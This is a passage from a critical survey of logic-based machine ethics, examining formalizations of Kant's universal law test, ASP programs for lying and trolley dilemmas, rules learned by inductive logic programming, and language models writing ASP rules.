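*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) encodes Kant's universal law test without answer sets. The system runs in Isabelle, a program that checks and searches for proofs, and adds about 100 lines to an existing version of dyadic deontic logic. In this logic, O{A|B} means that A is obligatory in circumstances B.

A maxim (C, A, G) means "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". A person wills the maxim if C → A holds for that person in every possible world. The maxim is effective if the person achieves G if and only if they will the maxim. The test follows Korsgaard's practical reading of Kant and prohibits any maxim that would be ineffective if everyone willed it.

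Singh applies the test to three cases.

| Case | Main assumptions | Reported verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | the goal requires someone to believe a falsehood, and nobody believes a falsehood that everyone tells | prohibited |
| Joke | the goal does not require anyone to believe the falsehood | permissible |
| Lie to a murderer who hides his purpose | the murderer believes the lie; people disbelieve what they take to be a lie; people expect others to follow universal maxims | permissible |

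None of these verdicts relies on an exception to a rule against lying. A joke has a different goal from a lie, and the lie to the murderer has different circumstances. Singh's treatment of the lie to the murderer follows Korsgaard's defence of it, but leaves out the case where the murderer announces his intentions, in which Korsgaard recommends refusing to answer.

The programmer still has to decide which circumstances belong in a maxim. Singh gives the example of a maxim of lying for easy money "when my name is John Doe". The maxim passes the test, although it should not, and Singh accepts that the system cannot determine which circumstances are morally relevant. In a program with defaults, a reader can find and challenge each exception, but here the exception is hidden in the description of the act before the test begins.

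Singh also says that dyadic deontic logic allows obligations to be retracted as the context changes. But this version, by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, carries a duty over to narrower circumstances whenever the duty can still be fulfilled there. The householder can tell a murderer the truth, so O{truth | asked} implies O{truth | asked ∧ murderer}. To make an exception, the programmer has to rewrite the duty as O{truth | asked ∧ ¬murderer}, and the classical honesty rule needs the same kind of rewriting.

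### What the Isabelle proofs establish

The printed definitions contain a mistake that undermines all three proofs. Singh restricts the test to well-formed maxims, whose circumstances do not already include the act or the goal. This is meant to exclude maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". But the formula requires the following to hold in every world:

¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A).

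In classical logic, ¬(C → A) means that C is true and A is false. A maxim is therefore well formed only if the person does not perform the act in any world, so the person does not will the maxim. The claim "if everyone wills this maxim, it is ineffective" is then true because not everyone wills it, so the test prohibits every well-formed maxim. The proof that lying is wrong uses neither the definition of a lie nor the assumption about trust.

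The proof about jokes assumes that the maxim of joking is well formed, so the test prohibits joking too. If "permissible" has its usual meaning of "not prohibited", Isabelle can prove that joking is permissible only because the assumptions contradict each other, and a contradiction implies everything. The proof about the murderer uses only two of its six assumptions, that the murderer's own maxim is well formed and that he is at the door, and neither concerns the effect of the lie.

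Singh checked the system against eight properties, such as that obligations never contradict each other. The system has all eight, while an earlier formalization by Moshe Kroy has two. None of the eight requires any maxim to be permissible, so these checks could not reveal a test that prohibits too much.

A weaker definition would match the prose. It requires only that the circumstances could occur without the act and without the goal:

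¬∀w (C → G) ∧ ¬∀w (C → A),

where w ranges over worlds. The argument against lying then works as intended. If everyone tells the falsehood, nobody believes it, the liar fails to achieve the goal, and the test prohibits the maxim.

The repaired system still does not show that jokes are permissible, because its axiom only specifies when a maxim is prohibited. According to a comment in the proof about the murderer, the common-sense assumptions are too weak to yield a prohibition. Inferring permission from this requires a default rule that whatever is not provably prohibited is permissible, and Singh's classical system does not include one.

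### Powers's proposal to use defaults for Kant

*Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2006) considers three ways a machine could apply the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme moral principle. The machine could deduce verdicts directly from the facts by checking maxims for consistency, add commonsense reasoning in a nonmonotonic logic, or revise a whole system of maxims to keep it coherent. A consistency test alone might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims, which is one reason to add commonsense reasoning.

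For the commonsense approach, Dyoub and colleagues report, the suggested formalism was Raymond Reiter's default logic, which can represent conditions that defeat a maxim. In Reiter's notation, the honesty rule is

(asked : ¬exception) / truth,

which means that if someone has asked, and it is consistent to assume that there is no exception, one may conclude that the duty to tell the truth applies. Powers did not implement any of the three approaches, and Lindner and Bentzen note that he did not work out the details of a formalization either.

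Kant's strict duties have no exceptions, so one could object to encoding them as defeasible rules. As long as the program contains no rule for `exception`, `truth ← asked, not exception` gives the same verdicts as `truth ← asked`. But Kant objected even to looking for exceptions, so he would have rejected the `not exception` condition itself, and Wright's strict rule omits it. Ganascia similarly says that Constant's theory requires default rules, whereas Kant defined the categorical imperative within classical logic.

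Defaults suit Kant's imperfect duties better. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he allows one such duty to limit another, as when love for one's parents limits what one does for other people. A program could represent this as a default duty to help, with an exception when a parent needs the same help.

Defaults could also represent the facts used in the universal law test, leaving the duty itself strict. Olson credits Powers with the point that promising survives occasional breaches. In ASP, the programmer could write:

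```
believed(P) ← promise(P), not distrusted(P).
```

With this default, a few people can break their promises without making anyone else's unbelievable. The exceptions apply only to the generalization about belief, so Kant could accept the default without weakening the ban on false promises. The programmer would still have to specify how many false promises it takes to make people distrust the rest.

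### General principles and particular cases

Ganascia hoped that defaults would reconcile generalists and particularists, since a program can use them to prohibit lying in general and still recommend lying to the Gestapo.

A particularist can reply that the list of exceptions never ends, because exceptions have exceptions of their own. Suppose the murderer has repented and wants to find the friend to warn him about an accomplice. The programmer now has to change the exception for murderers:

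```
exception ← murderer, not repentant.
```

This time the programmer rewrites a rule instead of adding one, because the old rule had no condition for further exceptions. Including such a condition in every rule would solve that problem, but someone would still have to think of each exception, such as the possibility that the man might only be pretending to have repented.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy makes a deeper objection. He argues that a fact that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. If you borrow a book from someone, that is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if you discover that they stole it from a library. The logic can represent this example easily:

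```
return_to_lender ← borrowed, not stolen.
```

But representing a verdict in the logic does not show that a general principle explains it. Three yes-or-no facts give eight possible cases, and a programmer could write a separate rule for each. A particularist could accept that program because it only records the verdicts. ASP can therefore express both particularism and the view that general principles explain verdicts, without reconciling them.

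A short program that gives the right verdicts in cases its programmer had not considered would be better evidence for generalism. Ganascia's program for Constant does not do this, as the example of the murderer who asks the time showed.

### How a missing death makes the push permissible

The trolley program shows how defaults can turn an omission into permission. Suppose the programmer lists the fatal effects of each crash separately:

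```
effect(crash(five, B), neg(alive(five))).
effect(crash(walker, B), neg(alive(walker))).
effect(crash(onlooker, B), neg(alive(onlooker))).
```

If the programmer forgets the last line, the solver evaluates the push as follows:

1. The agent pushes the onlooker onto the track. The train hits him at time 2 and stops.
2. Nothing in the program ends his life, so by the law of inertia he is still alive at time 3.
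3. The program counts an event as undesirable only if it ends a right, so this crash is not undesirable.
4. The rule against using a bad event to prevent another requires two undesirable events. Only the crash with the five workers is undesirable, so the rule does not apply.
5. The rule that compares the numbers of victims does not apply either, because it also requires the push to cause an undesirable event.
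6. The solver finds no prohibition, so the push is permissible.

The program used to have one answer set, in which the agent throws the switch. Now it has two, one for the switch and one for the push. Adding a preference for fewer deaths would leave only the push, because in the program the push kills nobody. The stricter rule suggested earlier, which forbids every bad effect without an excuse, would not rule out the push either, because in the program the push has no bad effects.

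Classical logic avoids this mistake only if it leaves the question open. Take a simple rule that an act is impermissible if it has a harmful consequence, and apply it to the householder's truthful answer:

| Encoding | Murder listed as a consequence | Murder left out |
|---|---|---|
| default permission | impermissible | permissible |
| classical rule, "if harmful, then impermissible" | impermissible | undecided |
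| classical completion, "impermissible exactly when harmful" | impermissible | permissible |

Completion repeats the mistake because it treats the incomplete list of consequences as complete. The one-way classical rule avoids this mistake, but it does not let us prove that any act is permissible, even an ordinary one such as eating breakfast.

Reversing the default does not stop a missing fact from leading the system to permit a wrong act. Olson treats a maxim as impermissible unless it can be proved permissible, but the main rule of that system permits a maxim whenever willing it as a universal law does not lead to a contradiction. If the programmer leaves out the fact that false promises destroy belief in promises, Olson's derivation of the contradiction fails, and the rule permits Karli's false promise unless some other fact produces a contradiction. Olson also warns that a true but incomplete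 description can have the same effect. Someone who describes a murder as destroying "a collection of cells" may get a verdict of permissible.

In other programs, a missing fact can create a duty. If the programmer omits `murderer` from the honesty program, the solver concludes that the householder must tell the truth. Ganascia's program for Constant gives the same result if the programmer leaves out the murder that would follow. Ganascia requires his agents to have adequate knowledge of the world, and remarks that better science therefore contributes to ethics. But the solver cannot check whether an agent's knowledge is adequate.

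ASP can detect some omissions by using both kinds of negation:

```
unassessed(E) ← occurs(E, T), not undesirable(E),
                not ¬undesirable(E).
```

The programmer must now state that harmless events, such as the train running along an empty track, are not undesirable. The answer set with the push contains `unassessed(crash(onlooker, main(2)))`, which shows the programmer that the program doesn't determine whether this crash is undesirable. But if the programmer forgets to state that a train hits people on its track, the program never derives the crash, so the rule can't flag it.

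## What the programmer supplies by hand, and attempts to learn it

Before a solver can apply a moral rule, someone has to state what each act leads to, how bad the results are and who is involved. Some of these statements are commonsense axioms, which describe how the world or people work. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* has a small example about a debtor who must repay $10 tonight but has gambled everything away. With a choice rule that leaves payment open, it becomes:

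```
broke.
0 {pay} 1.
← broke, pay.
```

The constraint encodes the axiom that people who are broke cannot pay. Without it, the program would have a second answer set, in which the debtor has no money and pays anyway. The axiom fits this story but is not true in general, since people without money can borrow some or ask a relative to pay.

### Inputs to each program

The table below lists the handwritten inputs to the main programs. It leaves out the rules that define a moral theory, except where they contain a value the programmer chose.

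| Program | Causal facts | Values and weights | Aims, intentions and beliefs | Descriptions of acts | Social facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant, 2007 | the truth leads to murder (no effect on the verdict) | someone must be trustworthy | none | answers as maxims of truth or lying | anyone with a maxim of lying loses all trust |
| Aristotle, 2007 | the truth leads to murder | lying is better than murder | none | which acts answer the question | none |
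| Constant, 2007 | the truth leads to murder | lies and murder are worse than anything else | none | which acts answer the question | none |
| Perjury, 2018 | the lie prevents harm | which duty gives way, once a court has decided | the statement is intentional | a material statement, and a lie | the witness is under oath |
| Trolley, 2007 | what each act does, and what stops the trolley | fewer deaths are better | which outcomes are intentional killings | none | none |
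| Trolley, 2015 | preconditions, effects and priorities of events | life is a right; harm depends on headcount | none | a push only moves a person | none |
| Doctor, 2017 | how many patients each drug cures or kills | helpfulness or the right to life, with weights | the aim is to cure | all three treatments are "uncertain cures" | none |
| Murderer at the door, with the 2018 causal model | preconditions and effects of events | none | none | the attack is automatic or chosen | none |
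| *The Wall*, 2026 | where the Falangists search and what follows | −4 for a killing, −3 for a harm | Pablo's beliefs | which replies he can give | the Falangists are hostile murderers who find some places credible |

Programmers may have made a decision even where the entry is "none". For example, the 2015 trolley program needs no facts about intentions because Berreby and colleagues decided that using an event as a means counts as intending it.

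The scores for *The Wall* involve a similar decision. Icard and colleagues acknowledge that a lie might be bad in itself, but treat this as negligible beside death and injury, so lying scores 0. Their scores are whole numbers, so the smallest possible penalty for lying is −1, which would cancel the cemetery lie's one-point advantage over the honest answer. Counterfactual principialism would then forbid the lie.

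The doctor's program also gives each group of patients a weight for how much it matters. Berreby and colleagues set every weight to 1, but they suggest that saving children might matter more than saving adults. If the patients who receive Beta are children and the programmer gives them a weight of 5, Beta's total rises from 5 to 25 when helpfulness is the value. Gamma's total is still 20, so act utilitarianism now chooses Beta.

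### One change that reverses each verdict

In every program, changing one handwritten input reverses a verdict.

| Program | Change | Verdict before | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant, 2007, as repaired | delete the requirement of trust | lying forbidden | lying permitted |
| Aristotle, 2007, with the preference for lying over murder | delete the murder that follows from the truth | lie | truth |
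| Constant, 2007 | delete the murder that follows from the truth | lie | truth |
| Perjury, 2018, after the court's decision | delete the oath | truth obligatory | lying permitted |
| Trolley, 2007, footbridge case | label the killing unintentional | watch | shove the man |
| Trolley, 2015 | swap the headcounts on the two tracks | switch permitted | switch forbidden |
| Doctor, 2017, act utilitarianism | replace helpfulness with the right to life | Gamma | Alpha |
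| Murderer at the door, with a ban on causing death | make the attack a choice instead of automatic | truth forbidden | truth permitted |
| *The Wall*, 2026, local principialism | delete the fact that the Falangists are murderers | lying permitted | lying forbidden |

A good program should produce some of these reversals. Double effect ought to give a different answer when the switch would kill five people to save one, and the law treats a lie under oath differently from a lie at the door. A camera could count the people on a track, and a court record could show whether a witness took an oath.

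Other inputs are moral judgments or disputed interpretations. Observation cannot establish whether a killing was intentional in the relevant sense, or whether a treatment should be measured by cures or by lives. Police records could not supply the fact about murderers either, because Icard and colleagues define it as being a murderer "by nature", which excludes the friend who intends to kill Ramon.

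### How much moral reasoning the program took over

In 2015, Berreby and colleagues set out to shift the burden of moral reasoning from the programmer to the program. They restated this aim in 2017, adding the word "comprehensively".

The two trolley programs are the best test because they cover the same dilemma. In the 2007 program, a handwritten rule labels the killing as intentional, whereas in the 2015 program the solver derives that the killing is a means of saving the five. This moves work from the programmer to the solver, but the programmer still decides that life is a right, that a means counts as intended, and that harm is measured by headcount.

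The 2017 program brings back labels of another kind. In shortened notation, it contains these lines:

```
effect(cure(X, G), displays(helpfulness)).
effect(kill(X, G), neg(displays(helpfulness))).
```

Berreby and colleagues had criticized the 2007 trolley program for stating moral facts directly in this way. Their own moral labels apply to every cure and every killing, so they would also work for a fourth treatment. The programmer therefore writes fewer labels, but the solver still does not derive them.

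No program could avoid this completely. A solver can determine what is permissible only if some rule connects permissibility to other facts, and someone has to choose that rule. The 2015 and 2017 programs achieve the aim for reasoning about causes and for applying principles, but not for choosing the principles or values.

### New facts or new rules

Icard and colleagues make a different claim, that handling a new moral situation means "adjusting parameters, not rules". Their two variants of *The Wall* do change only facts, but both also keep the same places and the same question. Other changes to the story require more:

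| New situation | What the programmer has to change |
|---|---|
| The Falangists find Madrid credible | one fact |
| The questioner is a friend | the facts about being a murderer |
| Pablo has to answer | the rule that lists his possible replies |
| Pablo tries to escape while the Falangists search Barcelona | the rule for escaping, which names Madrid |
| The Falangists ask when Ramon will arrive | the causal rules and the exception for lies, which refer to places |
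| An agent must decide whether to divert a trolley | the causal rules, the choices and the maxim about killing |

In the last case, even a moral rule has to change. The program's `kill` predicate represents someone killing a person on the basis of someone else's information, and the maxim forbids supplying that information. A trolley death involves no such information, so the maxim would not apply.

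The claim therefore holds for variants of a single story. Icard and colleagues say that the framework covers any case whose consequences a causal model can predict, but someone has to write that model for each new kind of case.

The distinction between parameters and rules also depends on notation. In the event calculus programs, causal laws are facts of the form `effect(E, F)`, so turning the side track into a loop changes only a fact. Icard and colleagues write their causal laws as rules, so a comparable change to their program would count as a new rule, even though the programmer has to know the same thing about the world in both cases.

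Modular design still makes programs easier to reuse and to criticize. Berreby and colleagues replace helpfulness with the right to life by writing three new lines, and the solver reapplies all eight theories to the three treatments. Four of the 24 verdicts change, all under act utilitarianism, double effect and the rule about benefits and costs. Since the rest of the program is the same, a reader can attribute all four changes to the new theory of the good. Someone who disagrees with the one-line version of Kant's formula of humanity can also replace that line and keep everything else.

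### Small stories and expected verdicts

The stories are small enough to work through by hand. *The Wall* has three parties, three places and five possible decisions. The 2015 trolley program has three groups of people and two actions, and the doctor chooses among three treatments.

Most of the evaluation checks that the program gives the expected answer. Icard and colleagues check that their program classifies Pablo's two lies as intended, and that its verdicts fit established ethical analyses of lying. Berreby and colleagues note that their single answer set, with the switch, agrees with experiments on people's judgments. Pereira and Saptawijaya compare six trolley cases with such judgments.

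Agreement of this kind is weak evidence, because the programmers knew the expected verdicts when they wrote the rules. The expected verdicts can also change even when the story doesn't, as two did for *The Wall* between 2025 and 2026.

Singh checked a Kantian system against eight general properties, and Sarmiento and colleagues proved that their program matches their definition of a cause. Hatschka and colleagues ran 1,000 games of Pac-Man, which tested how well a program follows a given rule in new situations, but not whether the rule is good.

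Even people who disagree about ethics can test a program by describing the same situation in two ways and checking that the verdict stays the same. The 2015 trolley program fails this test, because listing the five workers as five groups instead of one can make the switch impermissible.

Many of these researchers could reply that they want to clarify moral theories, not to control machines. Berreby and colleagues hope that turning a theory into code will expose its ambiguities, and Icard and colleagues say their framework does not settle the dispute between Kant and Constant. Small stories suit this purpose, since philosophers use them too. These researchers could also cite results such as one from 2017, when Berreby and colleagues observed that double effect does not address acts with only bad effects and recommended adding another principle. That gap is why their 2015 program permits a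 push that saves nobody.

They also concluded that some theories compare each act with its alternatives while others judge it alone, which is a helpful distinction. But their claim that the comparative theories permit exactly one act is wrong for rule utilitarianism, which they class as comparative and which permits all three treatments in their own results. Writing a theory in code clarifies it only if someone checks the code and its output against the theory.

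The defence also covers only part of Berreby and colleagues' aim. They call it vital that autonomous agents be able to handle moral restrictions, and their 2017 framework is meant for designing such agents. Such an agent in a hospital would have to obtain its facts without a programmer who already knows the story.

### Learning a rule from labelled answers

A programmer can have software learn rules from examples instead of writing every rule. For logic programs, this is called inductive logic programming. The programmer supplies background facts, positive and negative examples, and a list of the predicates that a rule may use. The software then searches for rules that, together with the background facts, yield all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

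Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi applied this method to customer service in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*. They wanted detailed rules that managers could use to evaluate what employees tell customers, because company codes require honesty and confidentiality but rarely specify which answers violate them.

In their main example, a customer asks about a product and the employee replies that it is environmentally friendly, which is irrelevant to the question. They regard this as dishonest because the employee is using a sensitive slogan to attract the customer. The training data consist of this answer and four others, which have only placeholder names:

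| Answer | Sensitive slogan? | Relevant? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| environmentally friendly | yes | no | unethical |
| xxx | yes | no | unethical |
| yyy | yes | no | unethical |
| zzz | no | yes | not unethical |
| eee | no | yes | not unethical |

The learning system, XHAIL, works in three steps:

1. It finds the conclusions that the new rules must yield, here that the first three answers are unethical.
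2. For each of these answers, it collects every fact that the list of predicates allows and turns the facts into the conditions of a rule. Replacing the name of the answer with a variable V makes the three rules identical.
3. It deletes as many conditions as it can while still fitting all the examples.

In shortened notation, the result is:

```
unethical(V) ← answer(V), sensitive_slogan(V), irrelevant(V).
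```

XHAIL took 1.671 seconds to learn this rule, but the third step should have deleted another condition. In these examples, the sensitive slogans are exactly the irrelevant answers, so either condition alone separates the unethical answers from the others. The longer rule is probably the intended one, but the data do not support it over the two shorter ones. An irrelevant remark about the weather, labelled as harmless, would have ruled out the rule that classifies every irrelevant answer as unethical, and a relevant slogan with the same label would have ruled out the one that does so for every slogan.

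The background facts also include a default that an answer is irrelevant unless the program can derive that it is relevant. If a customer asks which product does the least harm to the environment, and nobody has recorded that "environmentally friendly" is relevant to this question, the learned rule classifies a helpful answer as unethical.

With two further cases, each with its own examples, XHAIL learned three rules in 9.391 seconds. One of them concerns an employee who gives a client information about another client without checking that this is allowed. In shortened notation, the printed rule is:

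```
unethical(tell(B, info_about(B))) ←
    client(A), client(B), not authorized(tell(A, info_about(B))).
```

Under this rule, telling clients about their own affairs is unethical if any other client lacks permission to hear about them. The conclusion should be `unethical(tell(A, info_about(B)))`.

XHAIL learns from all the examples at once, so it slows down as they accumulate and has to start again when a new one arrives. For an ethical chatbot, Dyoub and colleagues therefore used another system, ILED, which revises its rules one case at a time. They gave it six labelled answers, of which the first four show how the rules develop:

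| Case | Facts about the answer | Label | Afterwards, an answer is unethical if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no evidence supports it | unethical | it is any answer at all |
| 2 | evidence supports it | not unethical | no evidence supports it |
| 3 | it exploits emotions and spreads a false belief | unethical | no evidence supports it |
| 4 | it exploits emotions but spreads no false belief | not unethical | no evidence supports it, or it spreads a false belief |

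The rules cover the third answer only after the fourth case. The fourth label has a larger effect, because after it exploiting emotions is no longer enough to condemn an answer. Yet Dyoub and colleagues also write that manipulating customers by evoking fear or sadness is unethical. The learned rules reflect the trainer's labels, even where the labels do not fit the principle the trainer wanted to teach.

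The trainer still supplies the facts about each answer, the labels and the vocabulary. Deciding that a slogan is "sensitive" or that an answer "exploits emotions" already involves much of the moral judgment. Dyoub and colleagues also wrote one rule by hand, that it is unethical to give customers incorrect information. They report the learned rules and, for XHAIL, the running times, but not how accurately the rules classify new answers. They leave tests in real chats for later.

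Older learning systems need different labels. Dyoub and colleagues describe MedEthEx, which deals with whether to accept a patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try to change the patient's mind. For each case, someone scores how well each act would satisfy each duty, on a scale from −2 to 2, and states which act is better. The system then learns when one act should take precedence over another. Dyoub and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure duties in this way, and their own method doesn't use the scores, though it still depends on the judgments behind them.

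In a 2020 review, Dyoub and colleagues say that ethicists should approve any automatically generated rules by consensus. People would then exercise judgment twice, when they label the cases and when they approve the rules.

### Language models as authors of rules

Language models can also write ASP rules. *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei, 2026) tested whether nine models could write a complete program from an empty file. The programs had to answer questions about images and videos, so the results measure the models' ability to write rules, not their moral judgment.

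Each model received 100 training examples with correct answers. It had up to an hour to write rules, run the solver on the examples and revise the rules. The researchers then tested the resulting program on 200 unseen questions, and repeated the whole procedure three times. The datasets supplied the facts about each scene and a logical version of each question, so the models wrote only the rules that connect them.

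The table gives the average accuracy of the four strongest models when shown no sample programs, and of programs written by people.

| Author of the rules | Computer-generated shapes | Real photographs | Videos of collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 97.5% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 41.8% | 86.7% |
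| people | 100% | 77.5% | no program available |

Across all the tests, including those with sample programs, the programs by Sonnet, Opus and DeepSeek V4 Pro failed on 2.5% to 4.2% of questions, mostly by giving a wrong answer. GPT-5's programs failed on 27.6%, and in about half of these failures the program gave no answer. On the photographs, GPT-5 did better, scoring 50.2%, when it wrote the program in one attempt without the solver. Some smaller models wrote code that the solver could not read, and others stopped before writing any rules.

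The videos are closest to the event calculus programs because they come with causal and counterfactual questions about colliding objects. Three models scored above 92% on these questions, which suggests that a language model could write much of the physical part of a trolley program. A language model might also help with commonsense axioms. Higuera Ruiz and colleagues cite 2025 work by Manuel Borroto Santana and colleagues that combines a language model with inductive learning of ASP rules to answer questions about everyday stories.

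Some errors would be harder to find in a moral program than in one about photographs. When a rule is missing from a program about photographs, the program often gives no answer, so the gap is obvious. A gap in a moral program, such as the missing death in the trolley case, can produce the verdict "permissible", which looks the same as a correct verdict.

Longer programs make this checking harder. Opus wrote an average of 343 rules for the photographs, while the program written by people had 57. The extra rules may be worthwhile when accuracy is the only goal, but these ethical programs are useful largely because a reader can inspect every assumption.

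The method also needs correct answers to learn from. People can agree on whether a frisbee in a photograph is yellow, but Kant and Constant would label the householder's lie differently. The same model could write a program that forbids the lie if trained on Kant's labels or one that excuses it if trained on Constant's, and either program could score 100% on test questions labeled by the same philosopher.
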